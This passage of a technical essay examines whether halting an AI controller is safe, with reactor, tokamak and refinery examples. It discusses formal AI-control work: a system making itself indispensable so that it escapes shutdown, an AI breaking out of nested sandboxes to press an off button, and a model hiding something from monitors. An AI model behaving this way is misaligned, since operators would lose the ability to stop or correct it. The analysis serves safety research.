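$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the agent's action $a_t$ leads to, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Doing nothing is an action, the noop, which is defined to have the same effect as the agent being off for that time step, so comparing an agent with inaction means comparing it with a halted agent.

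Another option is to compare the present with the starting state, but this gives the agent a reason to prevent changes unrelated to its own actions. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state. With some penalties based on this comparison, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt.

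The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. It solves this problem because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it fails when doing nothing is harmful. In another simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With some versions of the penalty, the agent learned to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had been off, so the penalty treats an intact vase as a side effect.

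Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, a variant of one from earlier work, which compares the agent's last action with doing nothing at that step. The agent then pays for moving the vase only once, when it also gets the reward, and has no reason to put it back. As for the distance $d$, they propose relative reachability:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

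$R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible states. The agent receives a penalty for each state that has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the method also projects both situations forward with the agent doing nothing, to catch delayed effects. This combination avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase simulations, and in one where the agent could push a box irretrievably into a corner. All three are tiny grid worlds, which the paper describes as simplistic.

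Krakovna and colleagues use a driving example to challenge their own preferred baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving normally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define in a way that works for every task.

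The older inaction baseline might well penalise the spill, because a car that had done nothing from the beginning would presumably still be parked. The stepwise baseline corresponds to halting the agent in the middle of the job, when halting a driver is dangerous. The better baseline includes a fallback, because "following the road" means that something else keeps steering.

### Caution as a condition on the halt

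Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the result of the halt an explicit condition. They want to define when a person is really in control of an AI system that she can ask to shut down, and they require three things:

- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever she asks.
- Vigilance: she asks whenever, given what she knows, she should expect continuing to turn out worse than halting.
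- Caution: $E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$, where $U_{S=0}$ is her utility if the system shuts down.

If all three hold, her expected utility is provably at least 0. This 0 is a neutral level chosen separately from the halted state, so the halted state can be worth less than 0. Being off is worth 0 by definition in the Off-Switch Game, but here it must be worth at least 0 for the system to qualify. With $c$ at 15, the robot in the worked example would not qualify.

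Carey and Everitt include caution because a system could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A vigilant person has no reason to ask for a halt that would hurt her more than letting the system continue. The system can do this without disobeying or deceiving anyone. It can also become indispensable without scheming, for instance if a factory lays off the crew that used to run the reactor by hand.

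The non-obstruction test requires a system to do at least as well for a person as shutting it down would, even if that person's values change. A system can pass because it is useful or because halting it would be a disaster, so passing doesn't show that halting it is safe.

The paper describes a cautious agent as one that "can always be shut down without disutility", but the formula is weaker than that because it only constrains average utility. Suppose that halting leaves people 1 unit above neutral on 99 days out of 100, and 50 units below it on the remaining day, when the reactor is full and something has gone wrong. The average is about +0.5, so the system counts as cautious, although the bad day may well be the one when somebody wants to stop it. The formula also counts the person's total utility, including benefits from before the halt, so an optimizer that has already saved 30 units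 of feedstock can ruin a batch worth 20 when it stops and still pass. An engineer would want a condition that holds in every state in which people might use the switch.

It is also hard to check, because it depends on the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes that favour small or reversible effects, including attainable utility preservation. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that method comes from the same work as the stepwise baseline. A substitute that treats doing nothing as the standard can't show that doing nothing is safe, and the car on the winding road would be a problem for it too.

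Carey and Everitt say that switching off an advanced system directly may be dangerous, for example if it is in charge of an electricity network. Ideally, they write, the agent would end its influence on the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". This is close to what a plant operator would want, but the formal model represents shutdown as a single variable that equals 0 once the system is off, with no steps for handing anything over. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, similarly describes an AI that won't resist its operators "when safe shutdown procedures are already designed and ready to execute", which leaves the design of those procedures to someone else.

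### An AI with the goal of being off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers an unusual proposal to give an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, with an off button between them. The inner sandbox is weak enough that any AI with dangerous abilities could break out and press the button. A less capable AI can't reach the button, so it does the work. The basic argument is that if a capable AI shuts itself down without doing any work, there is "no harm done". The effects of a halt are more pressing under this proposal because the AI chooses when to halt.

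Conitzer immediately calls that argument imprecise and adds conditions. The AI should shut down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much. It shouldn't blow up the world to make sure it is off, start other AI systems first, or delay its shutdown while it does something else. These conditions restrict what the AI does as it shuts down but hardly cover what stops working afterward. If the AI runs a reactor, requiring it to shut down quickly could also conflict with Carey and Everitt's responsible return of control because, as Bainbridge noted, operators need time with a process before they take it over.

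He also sketches a proof that people following the scheme would never create a dangerous AI. It assumes that:

- for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to break out of the inner sandbox
- people will test an AI between those two levels before they try a stronger one
- that AI will break out and press the button immediately
- people will then stop building stronger AI

None of these assumptions is about harm from the shutdown. The proof doesn't need such an assumption, because its conclusion is only about which AIs people create. The assumption about testing does make harm a little less likely, because an AI that shuts itself down during its evaluation probably has few people relying on it.

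Under the heading "Dependence", Conitzer discusses the difficult case of an AI that takes a long time to succeed in shutting itself down. By then, people have come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. He suggests that they could perhaps go back to slightly less capable AIs, "if the damage from the shutdown is not too immediate". In the reactor, this depends on the process safety time. But if the AI succeeded because something in the world had changed, such as a widely publicised discovery, the older AIs might now be able to shut themselves down too.

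He suggests fixing this by building the inner sandbox from puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves, so that a shutdown comes before anyone depends on the AI. That should help with an AI that would otherwise work on a puzzle for years, but it doesn't help if somebody publishes the solution.

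## When a controlled process can be let go

The formal models require somebody to supply a value for $c$, the harm of halting. For a physical process, control theory gives a way to start estimating it. An engineer removes the controller from a model of the process and works out whether and when the process would leave its safety limits.

### Three sets of states

Let $x$ be the state of the process, such as its temperature and pressure, and let $u$ be whatever the controller can adjust, such as the cooling. The state changes according to $dx/dt = f(x,u)$, and $u$ must stay within a range $U$ because, for example, a valve can only open so far.

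Let $S$ be the set of states within the safety limits. Alarms and trips check for this set.

A process that is in $S$ now may be unable to stay there. A reactor could be one degree below its maximum and heating up faster than full cooling can counteract. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to methods that override a controller when it is about to do something unsafe, therefore separates the states that would be safe with unlimited control from the smaller set that is safe with the controls the system really has. Engineers call the largest achievable set of this kind the viability kernel:

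$$V = \{x_0 \in S : \text{some } u(t) \in U \text{ keeps } x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

*Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) uses a stricter version, in which the controller must succeed under any disturbance within a known range.

If the state leaves $V$, even a controller that works perfectly can lose control of the process. In 1989, a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) cites media reports that its control hardware had not malfunctioned. The control laws had apparently become unstable because of limits on how fast the control surfaces could move.

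The last set describes a process after control ends. Let $u_{\text{off}}$ be whatever the equipment receives after the halt, which might be no cooling at all or a valve stuck in its last position. The halt-safe set is then

$$H = \{x_0 \in S : x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ when } u(t) = u_{\text{off}}\}$$

$H$ is forward invariant, in the terminology of the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), meaning that a process that starts inside $H$ stays inside it forever. $H$ always lies within $V$, because a controller could simply leave the controls at $u_{\text{off}}$.

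$H$ can be much smaller than $V$ because a controller, unlike a fixed setting, can respond to the current state of the process. Stein gives the example of a broomstick balanced on a hand. A person who keeps moving the hand can recover from a fair amount of tilt, so all those tilts belong to $V$. Once the hand stops, the stick stays up only if it is perfectly upright and still, so $H$ contains only that state.

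Much research on safe control is about staying in $V$. A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and changes any that would be unsafe. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the computation needed to find the whole safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so some filters only check that a backup path into a smaller invariant set exists. This is useful while the filter is running, but if the filter stops along with the optimizer, a process that was in $V$ may not be in $H$. Checking whether a particular state is in $H$ is easier because the control is fixed. An engineer can simulate the process forward from that state under a range of disturbances and see whether it crosses a limit.

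### Sixteen minutes or two

Suppose that the polymer reactor's temperature differs from its design value by $x$ °C, and that with time in minutes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.1x + u, \qquad |u| \le 1$$

The safety limit is 10 °C in either direction. The term $0.1x$ is there because a hotter reaction gives off heat faster, so a small deviation grows by about 10 per cent a minute if nothing opposes it. The controller can cool or heat by up to 1 °C per minute.

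At $x = 8$, the deviation would grow by 0.8 °C per minute on its own. With full cooling, it instead falls by 0.2 °C per minute, and the fall speeds up as the reactor cools. An active controller can therefore bring the temperature back, as it can from any deviation below 10 °C.

Now remove control, so that $u = 0$. The deviation becomes $x_0 e^{0.1t}$, and it reaches the limit after

$$T(x_0) = \frac{1}{0.1}\ln\frac{10}{x_0}$$

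That is about 16 minutes from $x_0 = 2$ and 2.2 minutes from $x_0 = 8$. $H$ contains only $x = 0$, and no real reactor can stay at exactly that value.

$T$ is the process safety time, measured up to the limit. *Process Safety Time* (2026), a talk by the oil company Chevron, also measures it up to a hazardous threshold. In *process safety time*, EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as ending at the hazardous event itself, which may come somewhat later.

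Suppose an operator needs five minutes to take over.

| Deviation at the halt (°C) | Time for full cooling to remove it (min) | Time to the limit with no control (min) | Deviation when the operator takes over (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 16.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 16.1 | 2.2 | past the limit |

At 2 °C the operator has plenty of time, but at 8 °C the reactor passes its limit almost three minutes before she is ready, unless the safety system trips it first. The threshold is about 6.1 °C. While the optimizer was running, it could have kept everything within limits indefinitely on either side of that threshold.

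Even 6.1 °C is optimistic, because it assumes she can cool the reactor as hard as the optimizer could. If her manual controls can cool it by only 0.5 °C per minute, she can't bring it back from above 5 °C. She has to take over before it gets there, and a halt is safe only from about 3 °C or less. The deadline for taking over is when the process leaves the set of states the fallback can handle, which can be well before it reaches the safety limit.

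The outcome also depends on what the halt does to the valve. If the optimizer was cooling at full power at $x = 8$ and the valve stays in that position, the temperature falls, passes its target after 16 minutes, and reaches the lower limit after 23. The reactor still isn't safe by itself, but the operator has about ten times as long as she would with no cooling.

### Performance bought with margin

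Engineers usually work out a process safety time when they design a safety system. EEMUA notes that the system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions, so someone has to define those conditions. A learned optimizer added later can move the plant beyond them.

It might do this by running closer to a limit, which is often more profitable. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from the production of an antibody drug, in which the best percentage of one particular form of the product is 35 per cent, the lowest permitted. Disturbances will then push the process below the limit from time to time. Keeping a margin reduces the violations but loses money by moving the process away from its optimum. That limit concerns the product, but the same trade-off applies to a temperature limit. If our reactor yields more when hot,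 the optimizer may hold it at $x = 7$ instead of $x = 2$. The time to the limit after a halt then falls from 16 minutes to 3.6, which is too short for the operator. A high-temperature alarm set at 9 °C would not sound at $x = 7$.

The optimizer can also shorten the time available after a halt without changing the temperature. Suppose it learns to keep more unreacted feed in the vessel, which makes the deviation grow at 30 per cent a minute instead of 10. The thermometer still reads 2 °C above target. After a halt, the reactor now reaches its limit in 5.4 minutes, but full cooling can reverse the growth only while the deviation is below 3.3 °C, and the reactor passes that point after 1.7 minutes. When the operator takes over at five minutes, the deviation is 9 °C, which is still within limits, but the temperature goes over the limit even though she opens the cooling valve fully.

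An ordinary safety system would give no warning of this before the halt. Vestal and Falin point out in *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications* that a safety function most often detects a failure by sensing that a measured variable has left its normal range. Here the temperature stays in range until the optimizer has stopped. An attentive operator might notice that holding the reactor at 2 °C takes three times as much cooling as it used to, but the valve's position could well be within its normal range.

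Five minutes may also be too little time if the crew has never seen the plant run this way. Chevron similarly expects ageing equipment and growing complexity to delay protective responses and reduce safety margins.

Stein describes the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downward, which adds weight and works against the lift from the wings. The X-29's designers deliberately accepted some instability at supersonic speeds to avoid these penalties, but this made the aircraft much more unstable at lower speeds. An error in its pitch could grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. Stein writes that if the controller of an aircraft like this fails, "you eject or you die", because no pilot could fly it for long without the computers.

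Stein worked at Honeywell, which supplied the X-29's control hardware and software. He reports that the design teams found out only at the last moment that the aircraft was almost too unstable to control with the hardware they had. The automated design tools they used early on had hidden the problem from them. Learned optimizers seem likely to make this worse, since their users often can't explain an optimizer's settings, let alone how those settings affected the margin.

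### What studies of learned controllers measure

Several recent studies show learned controllers going near or over limits. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) simulated a controller that learned a model of a polymer process from one batch to the next and tried to make as much polymer as possible. When the controller did not account for its model's uncertainty, it "frequently steers the system towards uncertain operating regions". It still allowed large violations in later batches, even after it had examples of the actions that caused them. The paper calls such learning unrealistic for chemical processes, and also tests a version that must respect the limits with 95 per cent confidence.

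*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) trains fast neural networks to copy a slower controller for nuclear reactors that raise and lower their power to follow demand. The original controller plans ahead with a model of the reactor, but the tests used changes in demand so steep that even it broke the safety constraints. The copies' violations were about 20 to 44 per cent larger than the original's in conditions like those they were trained on, and 10 to 24 times as large in unfamiliar conditions. With an added safety layer, the copies did about as well as the original in both cases.

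The controller's design greatly affects how often it breaks the process's constraints. In the simulated batches Brandner and Lucia tested, their learned programs broke no constraints when they only supplied the numbers in a recipe. Among the programs that controlled the reactor directly, the one with the fewest violations still broke constraints in 1.54 per cent of states.

But all these results are about violations while the controller is running. They concern $S$, and to some extent $V$, but not $H$ or $T$. A controller could hold the reactor at $x = 8$ all day without ever breaking a limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) sorts safety requirements by whether constraints must hold on average or at every step, and by whether they apply during training or deployment. Neither distinction covers the minutes after someone switches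 the program off.

There is little evidence that learned optimizers shorten process safety time. The mechanism is simple arithmetic, and the X-29 shows that pursuing performance can produce a system with a short process safety time. But published measurements of how long a plant or a power grid has after its learned controller stops are hard to find. Anyone with a simulator and one of these controllers could make them in an afternoon by cutting the controller off at random moments and recording how long the process takes to reach its first limit.

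### Ending a fusion plasma

Fusion researchers have studied the problem of stopping more directly, because they have to stop after every experiment. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine extremely hot gas, called plasma. A large electric current through the plasma produces part of the field. If the plasma becomes unstable, confinement can fail suddenly. This is called a disruption, and it can damage a large machine. To end an experiment safely, the control system has to reduce the current gradually, in a rampdown. At ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, the current has to fall from 15 million amperes to about 3 million, below which researchers expect disruptions to be benign.

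Van Mulders and Sauter (2026), in *On the timescales of controlled termination of tokamak plasmas*, estimate how quickly a tokamak can do this. If no energy crosses the plasma's edge, the magnetic energy that the current $I$ stores inside the plasma can only turn into heat:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L_i I^2\right) = -RI^2$$

If a plasma's internal inductance $L_i$, which sets how much energy a given current stores, and its electrical resistance $R$ stay constant, the current decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$, with $\tau = L_i/R$. One proposal uses $\tau$ as a reference for the minimum time needed for a controlled rampdown to a fifth of the starting current. It is 0.033 seconds for TCV, a small tokamak in Lausanne, 2.87 seconds for the much larger JET in England, 63.2 seconds for ITER, and 166.9 seconds for DEMO, a planned demonstration power plant.

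When the researchers simulated a rampdown in 60 per cent of that time, part of the current in the outer plasma reversed direction. Shrinking and reshaping the plasma during the rampdown prevented this, but they say further work is needed to establish whether a machine could make these changes that fast.

A tokamak plasma that performs better takes longer to stop safely. Doubling the confinement factor, a measure of how well the plasma holds its heat, raises $\tau$ by 90 to 97 per cent. In the chemical reactor, the optimizer instead shortened the time available after a halt.

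These times are still uncertain. Van Mulders and Sauter model plasmas heated only by their own current, and leave out the extra time to end a fusion burn. In an earlier simulation of DEMO that started from a burning plasma, shutdown took 255 seconds. A simpler model by Richard Fitzpatrick gives shorter times, 14.7 seconds for ITER and 38.4 for DEMO. Boozer (2025), in *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants*, rejects Fitzpatrick's analysis, partly because it leaves out the magnetic flux that the current produces outside the plasma. He argues that a safe shutdown may require controlling how the current is distributed within the plasma, which is difficult. A journal referee preferred Fitzpatrick's model, and the dispute doesn't look settled.

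Throughout the rampdown, something has to keep the plasma in position. *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak* (Nelson, Garnier and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for a machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building. SPARC's designers stretch the plasma vertically because a taller plasma holds its heat longer, but this also makes it prone to drift up or down. Near the planned operating point, the drift grows at up to about 70 per second, so it can double in roughly 10 milliseconds. The team calculates the largest displacement from which the coils can still recover the plasma, in effect the edge of $V$, and designs for a starting displacement of 5 per cent of the plasma's minor radius, or about 3 centimetres. Some of the shapes that SPARC might use during the rampdown are even less stable, with growth rates above 100 per second, so the controller may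 be needed most while the plasma is being stopped.

JET's experience supports this. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, report that most disruptions in JET's record-breaking campaign happened during termination. In one type of experiment, raising the current by about 15 per cent increased the disruption rate from around 20 per cent to around 50 per cent. This shows how much a modest push for performance can reduce the chance of ending safely, although no learned optimizer caused the increase.

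Wang and colleagues used machine learning to make stopping safer. They trained a model of TCV's rampdowns on 311 earlier pulses, only five of them at high performance, and used reinforcement learning to find a way down that avoided several kinds of instability. The existing rampdown had disrupted at about 80,000 amperes, and they aimed for 40,000. One early attempt failed because a small error in the plasma's position made the plasma far less stable. They added such errors to the training, and a later plan worked despite a similar error. After the initial trials, five high-performance pulses in a row ended at low current and low energy. In two attempts, they also raised the starting current by 20 per cent, beyond anything in their data for such plasmas. Both succeeded, even though one lost part of its heating.

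The researchers advise caution because the experiment had only nine pulses, two of which they used to fix a software problem. Still, an optimizer can widen the margin for stopping if its designers reward it for doing so. The learned program planned the rampdown in advance, and engineers entered the plan into the tokamak's ordinary control system, so the rampdown itself did not depend on the program.

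### Sorting systems by what happens on release

Some systems stay safe when their controller is halted. If the sign in the reactor equation were negative, so that $dx/dt = -0.1x + u$, every deviation would shrink by itself and $H$ would equal $S$. A tank of warm water behaves this way, since it drifts towards room temperature once its heater is off and needs no further control.

Other systems stay safe for a limited time after a halt, as the reactor at $x = 2$ does for 16 minutes. Halting them is acceptable if a fallback takes over while it can still bring the process under control. A nuclear power station is also in this group just after shutdown, because its fuel keeps producing heat.

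The X-29 at low speed and the plasma in SPARC are safe only under continuous control. If the controller stops, a person cannot take over in time, so another controller has to be running already.

Whether a halt leaves limited time or no useful time depends on the fallback and on what the system is doing. At $x = 8$, the reactor's 2.2 minutes are too short for an operator who needs five, but ample for an automatic controller that reacts within a second. Stein notes that an Airbus A320 that loses its electronic flight controls can keep cruising and descend with the help of a limited mechanical system, but a complete loss of control just before an automatic touchdown could be catastrophic.

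A plant can therefore change groups without any change to its equipment. After the optimizer moved the reactor from 2 °C to 7 °C, the operator could no longer take it over. An engineer who had approved the stop button at the old settings would have to check it again at the new ones. Tokamak operators could run this check continuously because, as Van Mulders and Sauter point out, the control system can calculate $\tau$ during the experiment from quantities it already measures.

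## Stopping a process plant: incident rates and hazards on the way down

People have been stopping refineries and chemical plants for generations, so the accident record ought to help test the second premise, that getting to the stopped state does no serious harm. Two figures are usually cited from that record, and both appear in a 2018 safety digest from the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. According to the digest, process safety incidents, such as explosions and toxic releases, occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation, and half of all such incidents in refining occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. These periods probably are riskier than normal operation, as the figures suggest, but the figures are old and it is hard to say exactly what they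 measure.

### Where the figures come from

The five-times figure comes from a 1995 guideline by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body within AIChE. The guideline cites the insurance broker Marsh McLennan's 1992 list of large property losses in the hydrocarbon and chemical industries. The figure is therefore based only on accidents from 1992 or earlier that destroyed a lot of property, and may leave out those that killed a worker but damaged little equipment.

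It is also unclear whether "five times" refers to the hourly incident rate or the number of incidents. CSB adds that, according to CCPS, a majority of incidents occur during startup, although startup takes up only a small part of a plant's life. If the hourly rate during startup were five times the normal one, startup would have to fill more than a sixth of the plant's life to produce a majority, which isn't a small part. If startup instead has five times as many incidents as normal operation, it does produce a majority, but its hourly rate must be far more than five times the normal one. For a plant that spends a tenth of its time starting up, the rate would be 45 times as high.

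The 50 per cent figure that CSB attributes to a 2010 study of refining incidents comes from a how-to article in Chemical Processing, *Tame Your Transient Operations*. In it, Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, two ExxonMobil engineers, explain how to review startup and shutdown procedures for hazards. They mention that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10 per cent of its time in transient operations but has more than half of its process safety incidents during them. They credit this to I. M. Duguid, who published an analysis of past incidents in three issues of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* in 1998. Near the end, they apply the same percentage only to "medium- and higher-risk" incidents.

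If a fraction $s$ of incidents happens in a fraction $f$ of the time, the hourly rate in that time exceeds the rate in the remaining time by a factor of

$$\frac{s/f}{(1-s)/(1-f)}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, the factor is 9. This is a minimum, because the share of incidents is more than half and the share of time is less than a tenth. If plants spend 5 per cent of their time in transient operations, the factor is 19, and at 2 per cent it is 49. The factor therefore depends heavily on the share of time, which Ostrowski and Keim give only as "less than 10%".

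At nine times the normal incident rate, a ten-hour shutdown carries only as much risk as 90 hours of ordinary running, or just under four days. Someone deciding whether to stop a plant needs to know the risk per shutdown, which also depends on how long the shutdown takes and how dangerous the plant normally is.

### What they mix together

Ostrowski and Keim use "transient operations" broadly. The term covers planned startups and shutdowns, running with a major pump out of service, changing to an unusual feedstock, and testing a safety device that might stop the unit. It also covers unplanned events, including unscheduled shutdowns, reactor runaways and losses of containment, even though their method is meant to prevent losses of containment. If Duguid sorted his incidents in a similar way, some of them are in the transient half by definition. A reactor that ran away during ordinary production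 would count as a transient incident, although nobody was starting or stopping anything.

Trish Kerin, who directs the safety centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws the boundary in much the same place. In Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), she says she would call runaways and overflows "emergency transient" operations. That is a sensible way to decide what a plant should prepare for, but a poor way to find out how dangerous it is to stop the plant.

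Accident rates for shutdowns also have a selection problem, because people often stop a plant when something has already gone wrong. Suppose operators stop reactors like ours 1,000 times. In 900 cases the reactor is healthy, and one of those stops ends in an accident. In the other 100 cases the reactor is already in trouble, and ten of those stops end in an accident. The overall accident rate is 1.1 per cent, about ten times the rate for healthy reactors. Some of the ten accidents in troubled reactors would have happened whatever the operators did.

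An AI system could be halted in either situation. If a government stops a model everywhere because one copy has hidden something from its monitors, most of the plants using it are presumably running normally. If an operator halts the optimizer because it has put the reactor in an unusual state, the reactor belongs with the 100. The 50 per cent figure doesn't measure the risk in either case.

Newer work distinguishes the kinds of shutdown more carefully. Vaughen (2020), in *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations*, reviewed more than 50 incidents involving startups and shutdowns, and distinguished ten operating modes across normal, abnormal and emergency operations. He traces the incidents to procedures and equipment that did not work as expected, after which people made quick decisions without understanding the hazards. In many cases, he writes, better maintenance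 or a proper check before restarting could have reduced the risk. CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, which Vaughen helped to finish, has separate chapters on planned, unscheduled and emergency shutdowns.

This is a clear improvement on pooling everything, but a collection of incidents can't give a rate without a count of the shutdowns that went well. When a listener at Kerin's webinar asked whether anyone keeps a database of refinery shutdowns, Kerin said she wasn't aware of anybody logging general statistics on shutdowns or startups. Companies presumably know how often their own units trip, and some may know what happened next.

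### What happens when a unit trips

CCPS defines a shutdown as a process that brings a plant "to a safe and non-operating mode". This definition includes a safe end state, but equipment has to pass through other conditions to reach it, and a trip can push it through them very quickly.

If the temperature in the polymer reactor exceeds its limit, the safety system overrides the ordinary controllers, shuts the feed valve and opens the cooling valve. Within seconds, reactive material stops entering the vessel, as the designers intended.

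When a reactor is shut down, the rest of the plant keeps running. The pump upstream pushes against a closed valve, and the pressure in its line rises until the pump trips or an operator diverts the flow. Downstream, a distillation column no longer receives anything from the reactor, but its heater keeps boiling off the remaining liquid. Heat that used to leave with the product stays in the reactor. Where vapour cools and condenses, the pressure falls, and material may flow backwards from a neighbouring vessel at higher pressure. A valve that normally only regulates flow may now be the only barrier between two incompatible materials.

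Each of these changes can push a measurement out of its normal range and set off an alarm. Engineers have usually tuned the automatic controllers for steady running, so operators may have to switch some of them to manual. According to Ostrowski and Keim, all transient operations require more work from people, and the main protection is often an operator following a written procedure. AIChE warns that the control room may also fill with people helping with the restart, while maintenance staff ask what happened and field workers get several requests for the same readings.

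In a planned shutdown, the crew might let the reaction run down, then cool, empty and flush the vessel before closing it off. A trip closes the feed valve first, which can leave the vessel full of hot, partly reacted liquid. CCPS gives two example timelines for an emergency shutdown, one ending in the plant's normal idle state and the other in "a different, safe state". The crew then needs to know which state the plant is in, and the ordinary shutdown procedure may not help. Kerin recalls that a chemical plant where she worked had a separate troubleshooting guide because the startup and shutdown guides might not cover an emergency stop.

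Operators also get little practice at shutting plants down. Ostrowski and Keim note that as plants become more reliable and go longer between maintenance shutdowns, operators become less familiar with anything outside normal operation. A learned optimizer that prevented upsets would presumably make this worse. Kerin expects AI to detect abnormal trends early enough to avoid some emergency shutdowns. That would be a gain, but it would leave the crew even less prepared for the ones that still happened.

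ExxonMobil's reviews of transient operations give some idea of how many weaknesses can go unnoticed in a plant. In late 2008, the company analysed about 1,200 findings from 27 reviews, or roughly 44 per review. Its policy is to run these reviews only after a unit has been through two rounds of conventional hazard study, so those rounds had probably missed most of the weaknesses found.

### False trips

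Sometimes a false trip, caused for instance by a failed sensor, stops a plant that had nothing wrong with it. The owner loses production and perhaps a batch, and the plant goes through an unnecessary shutdown and restart.

Designers can make false trips rarer, but this often raises the chance that the safety system misses a real emergency. Suppose that temperature sensors fail independently, and that each one falsely reads high once in ten years and has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real overheating.

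| Arrangement | False trips | Chance of missing a real overheating |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | one in 10 years | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | one in 5 years | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | very rare | 0.03% |

A second sensor makes a missed emergency a hundred times less likely but doubles the number of false trips. With three sensors, a single false reading doesn't cause a trip, and the protection is still far better than with one. Anyone who sets the conditions for automatically halting an AI system has to make a similar choice. A monitor that halts the optimizer at any small anomaly will rarely miss a real fault, but the crew will repeatedly have to take over a healthy reactor.

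False trips can also weaken the safety system. According to AIChE, pressure to restart may leave no time for proper troubleshooting, so people "do what fixed it last time". If a device keeps stopping the plant for no good reason, some people will be tempted to switch it off. CSB tells plants not to bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting during startups and shutdowns.

Managers can instead tell operators plainly that a needless stop is acceptable. At a refinery in Wisconsin, managers told the crew not to hesitate to switch off a pollution-control device that could ignite gas, even if the company had to pay an environmental penalty. An operator switched it off in good time on the morning of April 26, 2018. About four and a half hours later, a different part of the same unit exploded.

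### Husky Superior

*FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (CSB, 2022) is the official account of an accident that happened while a crew was shutting down a unit for planned maintenance, as the refinery did about every five years. No upset had forced the shutdown. The crew had a written procedure, and a manager with more than thirty years' experience of the unit was there to answer questions. The accident is therefore unusually useful for separating the hazards of shutting down from those that prompt a shutdown.

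Fluid catalytic cracking (FCC) uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil down into gasoline and other products. The powder circulates between a reactor, where it cracks the oil, and a regenerator, where air burns carbon off it at more than 700 °C. The unit therefore has air and flammable vapour in connected vessels, and in normal running a balance of pressures keeps the air and vapour apart.

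At Husky, the regenerator normally ran at about 3 pounds per square inch (psi) above the reactor, enough on its own to push air into the reactor. The tall column of powder above the valve between them exerted about 9 psi in the opposite direction, leaving a net 6 psi that kept the flow moving toward the regenerator. When the operators stopped the circulation and the powder drained out of the reactor, that 9 psi was lost, and nothing opposed the pressure from the air side.

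Honeywell UOP, which licensed the design, tells operators in its manual to fill the reactor with steam during a shutdown and raise its pressure about 2 psi above the regenerator's, so that the steam forms a barrier between the air and the oil vapour. It also tells them to keep some gas flowing through the main column, the next vessel along, to sweep out any oxygen. Under Husky's procedure, the crew instead kept the regenerator at the higher pressure. UOP had supplied its guidance when it designed the unit in 1960, but nobody had done a technical review of Husky's procedure for at least 25 years.

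The operator at the control board had never shut this unit down before. He stopped the oil feed at about 5:40 in the morning and closed the two valves between the reactor and the regenerator a few minutes later. One still read 2 per cent open, so colleagues went out and tightened it by hand. But valves of this type are meant to control the flow of powder, and they leak even when new. Five years of service had eroded a path through one of the two that stayed open even when the valve was closed.

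For most of the next four hours, the regenerator's pressure was 3 to 10 psi above the reactor's. The operator found it hard to balance the pressures exactly, so he kept the main column's pressure well below the regenerator's, telling investigators that he would rather "err on the side of caution". He was worried about oil vapour flowing back into the air side, as it had in the 2015 explosion at an idling refinery unit in Torrance, California. The pressure difference was meant to prevent this, but it drove air towards the oil vapour. Husky's staff had discussed the Torrance accident but had not recognised that air could also flow in that direction.

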